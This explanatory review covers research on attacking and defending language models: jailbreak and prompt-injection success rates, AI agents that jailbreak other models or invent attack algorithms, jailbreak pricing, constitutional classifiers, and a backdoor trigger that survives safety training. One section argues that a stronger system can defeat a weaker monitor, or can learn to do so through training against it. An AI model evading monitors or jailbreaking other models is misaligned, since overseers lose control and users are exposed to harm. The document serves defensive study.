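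Adversarial training had a clearer effect. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation in total, because each round required more of it. They were also harder to attack than smaller models when the attacker inserted the extra tokens near the end of the text instead of at the very end. No model reliably resisted tokens placed at the start.

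Howe and colleagues then compared the two sides' costs. For each model, they estimated how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after the developer has spent a given amount on adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the results lie close to a straight line, which means that

$$A = c\,D^{s}$$

where A is the attacker's computation, D is the developer's, c is a constant, and s is the slope of the line. If s = 1, a developer who doubles D forces the attacker to double A. The slope was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker could keep up by spending less than twice as much. Suppose, for illustration, that s = 0.8. If the developer spends 1,024 times as much, the attacker needs only 1,024^0.8 = 256 times as much.

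For a given amount of adversarial training, larger models took more computation to attack. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more computation than defending it, but none of the models tested was that large. In the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024), one of the researchers said that defense then required orders of magnitude more computation than attack, and that larger models are also more valuable targets. However, the developer does this computation once to protect the model on every input, while the attacker's figure is for a single input. A reusable attack would spread the attacker's computation over many inputs too.

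*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalyzes these experiments, using preregistered methods and decision rules. It measures how much computation the developer needs to bring GCG's success rate down to 10% or less. For spam classifiers with between 7.6 million and 2.6 billion weights, this computation grew in proportion to N^0.60, where N is the number of weights (95% interval for the exponent: 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times as much computation for defense, while its original training took ten times as much. As a result, the computation needed for defense fell from about 0.3% of that used in original training to 0.03% from the smallest model to the largest. Exponents for the other three tasks were between 0.35 and 0.49.

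This result doesn't contradict the slopes below 1, because Canale kept the strength of the test attack fixed while Howe and colleagues let the attacker use more compute. The experiments also varied the training schedule by model size, from 60 rounds for the smallest model to five for the largest. This may have made the small models appear to need unusually large amounts of compute to defend, and made the exponent too low. The four smallest models had the same schedule, but the exponent estimated from them has an interval of −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to settle the matter. No model trained on random strings instead of GCG attacks reached the 10% target.

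Canale also planted a hidden behavior that a trigger phrase would set off in five models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. A developer who knew the trigger could remove the behavior with 128 to 256 training examples, but when the developer didn't know it, the behavior survived safety training in four of the five models. As in Go, the weakness was much easier to fix once it was known.

How much harder a larger model is to attack also depends on the kind of attack. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured how much computation it takes to jailbreak a model on half of a set of harmful requests. Between the versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 7 billion weights, the computation needed rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for an attack that inserts requests into ready-made templates. Most of GCG's increase probably comes from running a model 14 times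 as large, since GCG runs the target many times at every step. An attacker with a good template avoids most of that computation.

Further training can even make a model easier to attack. In the same study, the template attack succeeded on 50% of requests to one 8-billion-parameter model after the first stage of its assistant training, and on 90% after two more stages.

### More reasoning before the answer

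A developer can also let a finished model reason for longer before it answers, much as KataGo can search for longer before it moves. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models, without adversarially training them for the tests. In one, the user asks an arithmetic question and the attacker tries to make the model answer 42. In another, a web page tells the model to output a particular word.

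On tasks with a clear rule like these, longer reasoning usually made attacks less successful, often bringing the success rate close to zero. It did not reliably help with harmful requests, because longer reasoning doesn't settle what a vague rule means. Attackers often found wordings that left it unclear whether an answer would break the rules, and even human judges disagreed about some of the replies.

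Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same pattern in 12 open models. In one test, they instructed QwQ-32B in its prompt to ignore injected instructions. When they raised the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share it ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. Longer reasoning made little difference on harmful requests.

The benefit also depends on hiding the reasoning from the attacker. Wu and colleagues found that longer reasoning more often contained the secret, or the harmful or injected content, that the model should have kept out of its answer. If each token has a 0.01% chance of revealing a secret, independently of the others, the chance of a leak is about 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000. A leak in the reasoning matters only if the attacker can read or use it, but tools that the model calls while reasoning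 can make that possible.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning improves robustness more in models that are already robust. Its explanation is that reasoning helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data, and adversarial training can increase that resemblance. If so, longer reasoning would be a useful addition to adversarial training but a poor substitute for it.

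### The gap between attacker and target

These studies mostly change the target. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) varied the ability of both attacker and target. The researchers took 22 open models, trained away their refusals, and used them to write jailbreak prompts. They tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, with 29 targets. They counted an attack on a harmful request as a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked, and for each pair they used the best result from four attack methods.

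They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from the sciences to psychology and philosophy. If a model answers a share p of the questions correctly, its log-odds are

$$\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The capability gap δ is the attacker's log-odds minus the target's. A positive gap means that the attacker did better on the exam. For each target, the log-odds of a successful attack rose roughly in a straight line with the gap. The median line across the targets, leaving out a few early Llama models from Meta that fit poorly, was

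$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{success rate})=1.73\,\delta-0.79$$

With equal scores, the gap is zero and the predicted success rate is 1/(1 + e^0.79), or 31%. Each one-unit increase in the gap multiplies the odds of success by e^1.73, or about 5.6. The table applies this to a target that answers 70% of the exam questions correctly.

| Attacker's exam score | Capability gap | Predicted attack success rate |
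|---|---|---|
| 24% | −2 | 1% |
| 46% | −1 | 7% |
| 70% | 0 | 31% |
| 86% | +1 | 72% |
| 95% | +2 | 94% |

In log-odds, the gap between scores of 90% and 96% is about as large as the gap between 62% and 82%. Among very capable models, a few more or fewer correct answers can therefore change the predicted success rate a lot.

The exam score is a proxy for the attacker's skill at jailbreaking and the target's resistance to it, which are harder to measure. Two targets can have the same score but very different safety training. An attacker must be stronger to reach the same success rate against the better-trained target, so that target's line lies further to the right. If better training lowered the constant in the formula from −0.79 to −1.79, equally capable attackers would succeed 14% of the time instead of 31%. Attackers would need a capability gap of about 0.58 to get back to 31%.

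Panfilov and colleagues saw such differences in practice. The line for Meta's Llama 3 family lay to the right of the others. Four early Llama models resisted even much more capable attackers, though the Llama 2 models among them were also known for refusing harmless requests. Better attack methods moved the line to the left and made it steeper.

An attacking model's success correlated more strongly with its scores in social-science subjects than with its scores in science and mathematics. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that persuasion and an understanding of people may help a model write jailbreaks, but the correlation doesn't prove this.

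The trend also doesn't prove that ability itself makes a target harder to attack, because developers may have given their more capable models more safety training. Howe and colleagues suspected that safety training had a similar effect on their own results. Larger chat models were more consistent at resisting attacks meant to make them comply with harmful requests than larger classifiers were at resisting attacks on their tasks, and only the chat models had received safety training.

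### A weaker monitor and a stronger system

The same formula gives a rough prediction for a monitor if we treat it as the target and the system it checks as the attacker. Developers have a reason to use a small, cheap model as the monitor, because it may have to read everything the system produces. If the monitor scores 70% on the exam and the system scores 95%, the formula predicts that the system's attacks on the monitor will succeed 94% of the time.

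Using a second copy of the system as the monitor would lower the prediction to 31%. Lowering it to 5% would take a monitor about 1.25 units ahead of the system. If the system scores 90%, the monitor would have to score about 97%. A company can do this for its weaker models but not for its best one, because it has no more capable model to use as the monitor.

There are several reasons not to take these numbers literally. The targets in the study were chat models that had to refuse harmful requests, while a monitor has to notice harmful behavior, which may be easier or harder. No attacker in the study scored above about 62% on the exam, so predictions for systems that score 90% or 95% are extrapolations. Even within the study, the line may underestimate attackers' success when the target is much more capable. At a gap of −3.5 it predicts a success rate of 0.1%, but the researchers report only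 that success rates beyond that gap stayed at or below 20%.

The attackers also had up to 25 attempts and could learn from the target's replies. If each attempt had the same independent chance of working, a 31% success rate over 25 attempts would mean only a 1.5% chance per attempt. Requests differ in difficulty, so the actual success rate on the first attempt could be higher or lower. A monitor that needs to catch only one failed attempt could do much better than this calculation suggests.

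Special training can change the prediction in either direction. Training a monitor for one narrow job might protect it, as safety training protected the early Llama models. Training an attacker against a particular target helps the attacker instead. The Go adversary was a much weaker player than KataGo, so a prediction based on general playing strength would have been that it would almost never win. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that specially trained attackers could fail to fit the relation they found, but note that current ones often work poorly against newer targets.

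A developer could also train such an attacker by accident. Developers often train one model to score well with another, and *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* argues that the first model will usually learn to exploit the second one's mistakes. If training rewards a system for getting a monitor's approval, the system practices repeatedly against that monitor, much as the Go adversary did against KataGo. It might learn to get past a monitor that is more capable overall, and neither model's exam score would show this.

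## What happens when AI systems do the attacking?

AI systems already attack other AI systems by writing prompts, reading the replies and revising the prompts. Some also design the attack methods. In experiments so far, people choose the targets and goals. Companies also run such attackers against their own models. Google DeepMind (2025), for example, built an automated system that searches for prompt injections that work on Gemini, because searching by hand is slow.

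### Models that jailbreak other models

Most capable models refuse to help jailbreak another model. In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, by Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025), one of the researchers, an experienced red teamer (someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses), talked a model into helping. The team then used the same conversation to turn almost every other model they tried into an attacker.

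The attacking model had black-box access to the target. In each cycle it planned an approach, talked to the target for several turns, and received a verdict from a judge model. Its failed conversations stayed in its context, so it could draw on them in the next cycle. In an early version the attacker judged its own attempts and overcounted its successes, so the final scores came from a second judge whose verdicts the attacker never saw.

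Claude Sonnet 3.7 jailbroke GPT-4o on 97.5% of a standard set of 200 harmful requests, about the same rate as expert human red teamers. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was harder to jailbreak, and the best attacker against it, OpenAI's o3, succeeded on 60.5%. Newer models were also much better than older ones at jailbreaking copies of themselves, which suggests that models' attacking skill had grown faster than their resistance.

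*Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025) relied even less on people. Four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, held whole jailbreak conversations on their own. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) gives their overall success rate as 97.14%, but that figure doesn't show how well the most robust targets resisted.

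### Agents that invent attack methods

*Claudini* (2026) automated research into attack algorithms. Claude Opus 4.6, running as a coding agent, received the code and results of 33 published algorithms and a program for scoring new ones. It repeatedly wrote a new algorithm, ran it and studied the result. These algorithms, rather than the agent itself, produced the attack prompts by searching for short strings of tokens that would force a chosen output. The search required white-box access to the target model.

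The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe and can serve as a filter for another model. The agent developed its algorithms on one harmful query, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Every method had the same computing budget. The best published algorithm got 47.5% of the queries past the filter, while two runs of the agent, with 100 experiments each, produced algorithms that reached 75% and 80%.

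In another run, the agent practiced by making three small, unrelated models output random tokens. The best resulting algorithm then beat the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, which Meta had trained to resist prompt injection, in all 50 tests. The best published algorithm succeeded 82% of the time, even after automated tuning. The tests only required making the model output one particular word, which is easier than making an agent complete a harmful task.

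The agent depended heavily on earlier human research. On one of the small models, its best loss was 0.12 when it started with all 33 algorithms and 2.12 when it started with only GCG and internet access, where a lower loss is better for the attacker. Most of its progress came from recombining and tuning known methods.

*Claudini* weakens the conclusion by Tramèr and colleagues that adaptive attacks can't be automated, but doesn't overturn it, because the agent had to minimize a single number rather than find the flaw in an unfamiliar defense. In an earlier test that *Claudini* cites, the best agents broke 75% of the image defenses written as security exercises but only 21% of those from real research.

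*Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that looks for explanations of why its targets fail. One AI agent writes down why the target might fail and what evidence would prove this wrong. Another designs an attack to test the idea, and a third checks whether the target failed for the predicted reason. The system attacked the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, running each with three Chinese models in turn, without access to the models' internals.

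The system keeps an explanation only if at least one confirming test caused real harm in the sandbox, at least three tests confirmed it, and

$$\frac{\text{confirmations}+1}{\text{conclusive tests}+2}\;\ge\;0.6$$

Three confirmations in four tests pass, at 0.67, while three in five fail, at 0.57.

After at most 100 trial attacks in each setting, the system got one attempt at each new test case, with no feedback. It succeeded in 47.0% of cases on average, compared with 32.8% for the best rival search method. The comparison has two weaknesses. The rivals used a different model to discover their attacks. They also did worse on average than the attacks already published with the three benchmarks, which averaged 37.0% when Mao and colleagues replayed them unchanged. On one benchmark, the published attacks did slightly better than the new system.

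The explanations also helped with defense. Mao and colleagues wrote patches that removed the conditions the attacks relied on, and the attack success rate on one benchmark fell by 41 percentage points. The best general-purpose defense lowered it by about 14 points less. A new search for attacks against the patched agents would be a harder test.

### Automated attacks on leading models

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. The attacker, an open model that does not refuse requests, had black-box access to them. The strongest attack was a tree search, in which the attacker wrote several versions of a prompt, kept the most promising and developed them further, for up to three steps. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company,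 rated the reply harmful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, such as encodings | 0.2% | 0.04% | not tested |
| Tree search, counting only attempts that drew a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |

The original version of the study, from June 2026, reported higher tree-search success rates, 6.1% for Fable 5 and 11.5% for Opus 4.8. It used three judges, one of which confirmed almost every apparent success.

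Fable 5 did best against the tree search largely because it often returned nothing. It replied to 56% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts combined, while Opus 4.8 replied to 91%. An empty reply still prevents harm, so 5.0% is the better measure of protection. But the last row suggests that the tree search worked about as well on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8 when the model replied. Fable 5 was harder to persuade, however, even when it replied. Persuasion succeeded in 0.7% of the attempts that Fable 5 answered and 3.1% of those that Opus 4.8 answered.

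Fable 5.1 was less robust than the older Fable 5, especially to a single persuasive rewording, but the size of the difference is uncertain because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1. A stronger attacker could probably reach much higher success rates against both models. The attacker in these tests was far less capable than its targets, which usually lowers success, and the search was short.

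### One attempt or fifteen

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measures how much an attacker gains from further rounds. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked and defended in 21 scenarios, such as reviewing a paper or sorting support tickets. The attacker saw the defender's earlier replies, but the defender had no memory of earlier rounds.

When only the first round counted, attacks succeeded in none of the contests against Opus and GPT-5.4 and in 1.0% of those against Gemini. Within 15 rounds they succeeded in 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and the rates were still rising when the contests ended. (An earlier abstract by Jain and colleagues gave a range of 8.3% to 19.0%.)

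Repetition alone could produce an increase like this, since at least one of 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed 14% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a control on three scenarios. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests. With the same number of attempts but no record of them, it succeeded in none of 36. The sample is small, but the control separates learning from repetition, which the earlier tests of adaptive attacks on language models did not do.

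The models also had different weak points. In a larger follow-up, attackers got Opus to reveal a secret in 30 of 60 contests, compared with 6 of 60 for GPT-5.4. Gemini accepted forged instructions from a supposed authority in 26 of 60, while Opus never did. Adding a paragraph telling the defender to trust the original task over later additions stopped every attack in two scenarios that relied on forged authority, but had no effect on how often defenders revealed the secret.

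### Training attacker and defender together

A developer can also use an automated attacker to train a defense. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how OpenAI did this at a very large scale. The method is self-play, in which an attacker and several defenders train against one another. It has the same structure as adversarial training for image classifiers, except that a language model searches for the attack. Each round has seven steps:

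1. The training program picks a task, such as a coding job with its files, and one of the defenders.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly put text, such as an email or a web page, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak private data.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises. It then submits a final version, and the program discards the trial runs.
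4. Automated checks give the attacker no reward if it changed anything that a real outsider couldn't control.
5. The program inserts the final attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it achieved its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its task, so refusing everything doesn't pay.
7. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights of both models to make rewarded behavior more likely.

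In smaller experiments, defenders that trained against an improving attacker became more robust than those that trained against a fixed one. With only one defender, the attacker often settled on a few similar attacks. Using many defenders with different weaknesses made the attacker vary its attacks.

The full version, GPT-Red, started from GPT-5.5 and trained against OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5. Its training took about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to write attacks for the training of GPT-5.6.

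GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from a public prompt injection contest, compared with 13% for human red teamers, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). Part of the difference came from testing attacks on the target. As an attacker, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it couldn't test its attacks first, and much better when it could.

GPT-5.6 was much harder to attack than earlier models. On the same kind of scenarios, GPT-Red's attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time. The version called GPT-5.6 Sol failed against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which are user messages that try to override the developer's instructions. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered a new type of attack that worked about 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on Sol. OpenAI also reports that Sol's normal abilities did not decline and it did not start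 refusing legitimate requests.

### Did the gain hold against other attackers?

Most of those results come from attacks by GPT-Red, which also supplied the training data. Wallace and colleagues held back some material for testing, including every task in which an agent works on software. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in these tests, but GPT-Red had written those attacks too. The model also resisted every human attack from the contest, although the scoring program wrongly counted one as a success. But people had written those attacks for other models, so this was a static test.

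Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, reported an independent adaptive test two months later. They trained a small, 4-billion-parameter attacker using only black-box access. When trained directly against Luna and Terra, two versions of GPT-5.6, the attacker never succeeded. After training first against an older, weaker model, it succeeded against Luna within ten tries in 87.5% of test cases. Further training against Terra brought its success rate there to 45.0% and raised its rate against Luna to 93.8%.

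Training with GPT-Red didn't make all versions of GPT-5.6 robust to attackers from outside OpenAI. It may still have made them much harder to attack, since older training methods failed and a standard fixed attack never worked on either version. The results also don't contradict OpenAI's figure of 0.05%, which is for direct injections against Sol. Yin and colleagues used hidden injections and a medium reasoning setting, while OpenAI tested its models at a higher one. Luna and Terra may also have had different amounts of robustness training.

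*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) tested the same small attacker and three others, including PIMiner, against Claude Haiku 5.5, which resisted them much better. The most successful attacker broke 6 of 97 scenarios with up to 529 attempts at each, PIMiner broke 5, and a fixed text broke 4. In *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), PIMiner had succeeded in 40.0% of cases from the same benchmark against the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, with only about ten queries per case. Nobody had trained the small attacker against Claude models, so it might do better with such training.

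An automated attacker can also miss weaknesses because it keeps using whatever worked before. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test against Gemini 3.8 Flash in which a general attacker with 150 attempts failed in 60% of scenarios, while one limited to a single class of techniques failed in only 36%. The general attacker had overlooked attacks it could have used.

Training a model on a narrow set of attacks can make it more vulnerable to other kinds. In another cited experiment, developers added attacks based on two templates to a model's training, and the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. *PIPETTE* (2026) addresses this by rewarding the attacker for finding varied attacks while the defender trains on them.

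### Practice, attempts and the cost of failure

The attackers had very different opportunities in these experiments and faced different targets and tasks, so the success rates in the table can't be used to rank the attackers.

| Experiment | Practice before the test | Attempts per test case | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | Up to 100 attacks on the same agent in other cases | 1 | 47.0% on average |
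| Franco | None | A search of up to three steps | 5.0% on Fable 5, 8.5% on Opus 4.8 |
| Jain and colleagues | None | 15 | 7.9% to 16.8% |
| Yin and colleagues | Weaker models, then the target | 10 | 45.0% on GPT-5.6 Terra |
| Damianakis and Psounis | None for the best attacker | Up to 529 | 6.2% on Claude Haiku 5.5 |

Practice helps most when the attacker sometimes succeeds. The training method that Yin and colleagues used compares several attacks on the same case and strengthens whatever set the successful ones apart. If all of them fail or all of them succeed, it learns nothing. With K attacks that each have an independent chance s of success, the probability of a mixed result is

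$$1-(1-s)^K-s^K$$

With eight attacks and s = 5%, this is 34%. With s = 0.01%, it is 0.08%, so nearly all the training effort is wasted. A robust target can therefore stop an attacker from learning, unless the attacker can first practice on a similar but easier one. The choice of practice target mattered a lot. When Yin and colleagues started the attacker on GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-5 nano, it later succeeded against Luna in only 1.4% of cases.

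An attacker's learned skill also carries over to new models better than the specific attacks it writes. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attack sequences, the sequences worked again on the same model in 67% of trials but on a different model in only 12%. Yin and colleagues trained an attacker against Terra that wrote new attacks for each case. It succeeded within ten tries in 47.3% of cases against GPT-6 Luna, a newer model it had never encountered. The two studies used different tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

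Practicing on a copy of the target helps an attacker even more. GPT-Red practiced in a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real agent. It achieved all three of its goals, including cutting an expensive item's price to 50 cents and canceling another customer's order. The failed attempts happened in the simulation, where they couldn't alert anyone.

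As in most earlier research, these attackers lost little besides computing time when an attempt failed. Damianakis and Psounis point out that such tests favor the attacker, because a real attacker rarely knows so much about its target and risks getting caught with every failure.

Another control by Jain and colleagues comes closest to testing what happens when failed attacks have consequences. Attacks succeeded in 31 of 54 contests when the defender forgot each attempt, but in 17 when it remembered them. When the researchers also rewrote the attacker's instructions to suit a continuing conversation, attacks succeeded in only 8. Memory alone cut the attacker's success by almost half, since the defender couldn't report the attacker, block it or end the contest.

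## Have any defenses held, and at what price to the attacker?

Some defenses for language models have held well enough that breaking them now takes a skilled person weeks or costs thousands of dollars, but none stops every attack. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably out of reach for every developer at present.

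### What a price measures

If each attempt costs c and works with probability p, an attacker pays c/p on average for a success. At 10 cents per attempt, a success costs an average of $1 against a system that fails one time in ten, and $10,000 against a system that fails one time in 100,000. A survey of broken defenses would list both systems, but an attacker who stands to gain $500 can expect to profit only from attacking the first.

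The value of an attack also depends on how long it keeps working. Companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). A jailbreak that costs $14,000 to find costs $14 per request if it works for 1,000 requests, but $1,400 per request if the company blocks it after ten. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can patch the copies people already have. *Security Stress Test*, a study of the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, points out that a shared jailbreak for such a model works indefinitely.

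### Prices for four leading models

In July 2026, FAR.AI put prices on jailbreaks in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own, while the others add something to the prompt, change its form or follow up on the reply. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer put together 500 more.

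They tested the combinations on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. Those that worked on at least half were tried on 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half were tested on all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of a domain's 72 requests (75%).

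| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average price of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The first two prices are averages over all the jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one, but has to make sure that it is reliable. For this case Timm and colleagues estimated the price as roughly

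$$\text{cost per attempt}\times\text{combinations tried}\times\text{attempts per combination}$$

with a correction for jailbreaks that are near-copies of each other. Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, one combination in 50 works, and confirming one takes 103 attempts. An attacker who confirms every combination pays 0.05 × 50 × 103, or about $258. An attacker who first tries each on eight requests, and goes on with only the one in ten that look promising, makes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per combination and pays about $44. With this kind of screening, the estimated price was between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. Biology was the exception, since the random search found no universal jailbreak there for any of the four models.

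The figure of $14,000 is a lower bound. If 0.3% of all combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. The researchers found none in their sample, so they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% work, and they priced the search on that basis. The test shows that finding a universal jailbreak by random search is expensive, but it can't rule one out even among these known techniques, because 0.3% of 100 million combinations is 300,000.

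Grok's results in biology suggest that how hard a model is to jailbreak depends on where its company has put its effort. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer version did no better in the other four domains. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, likewise attributes resistance to engineering investment. Testers broke every system, but for some models the time they needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the differences in resistance.

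### How far to trust the prices

The combinations were fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that learn from the target's replies because running them on every request would have cost too much. They note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The low prices are therefore more informative than the high ones. Anyone with the same tools could break Grok 4.5 for about the stated amount, and a better attacker would pay less. The result for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol comes from a static test, and such tests made many earlier defenses look far stronger than they were.

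The count of universal jailbreaks is also probably too low. In a check against human labels, the automated judge missed 23.6% of successful replies and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If those errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak that really worked on 90% of requests would score 0.9 × 76.4% + 0.1 × 2.3%, or about 69%, and miss the threshold. The judge didn't check whether the dangerous answers were correct. The prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

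A model with no universal jailbreak can still give some harmful replies. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, an adaptive search succeeded on 5.0% of individual requests to Fable 5. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* also measures individual successes, using attacks collected in public contests. In November 2026, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of getting GPT-6.2 Astra to help with chemical weapons and a 2.9% chance with biological weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, the figures were 5.7% and 6.2%.

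Gray Swan's contest that month drew 4,508 people, who sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. About 2.8% of the messages succeeded, but nearly three quarters of the participants never succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 230 of them for an even chance of at least one success against GPT-6.1 Terra, and six against Nemotron.

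Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, argued for a decade that attackers had the upper hand. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, he said that defense now seems to be winning on one problem, stopping language models from giving detailed help with harmful requests over many turns. Such a jailbreak is harder than an image attack, which needs only one wrong label, because it has to make the model understand a harmful request and keep helping for thousands of tokens without triggering a monitor. Gleave still estimates that a determined expert can break the best models in weeks, and FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break an open model.

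### Constitutional classifiers

The best-documented of these stronger safeguards is Anthropic's. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters trained from a "constitution", a written list of what is and isn't allowed. A language model uses the list to generate many harmless and harmful example conversations. Other programs translate and reword these and disguise some as known jailbreaks. One classifier trained on the results checks the user's prompt. Another scores the model's reply after every token and can stop it partway through.

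Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could use a single jailbreak to get a guarded model to answer ten questions about weapons. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got it to answer all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. The guarded model was a prototype that refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version let through 4.4% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, compared with 86% for the model alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

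The company then put a guarded model online for a week in February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking it. The system held for five days. On the last two days, four participants got answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

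The demonstration was easier than a real attack for two reasons. An automatic grader told participants how good each answer was, whereas a criminal would have to find that out by following the answer's instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have watched for users who repeatedly triggered them and fixed the weaknesses those users found.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate filters with one that reads each reply together with its prompt, and then reduced the computation the system needs. In the table, an attack counts as a serious break if it got more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail of a full answer, and as a universal break if it got all eight.

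| System | Queries from testers | Serious breaks | Universal | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 |
| Combined filter | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. It blocked 0.05% of conversations in real traffic, compared with the additional 0.38% reported in 2025.

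The reduction in computation is much better established than the gain in robustness. At the rate found for the separate filters, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 serious breaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The questions and rewards also changed between rounds. According to a footnote, experts outside the reward program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using substantial effort and automated tools.

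Attackers who get past these filters may also get worse answers, because disguising a request or a reply can make the model less competent. Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one such attack and 49% with another. Developers can't count on this loss, however. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which it disappears as models become more capable.

### A jailbreak that took a model offline

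Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Before the release, Anthropic's staff, outside firms and two governments spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. On June 12 the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

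According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cause was that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Weaker ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried could write the same demonstration.

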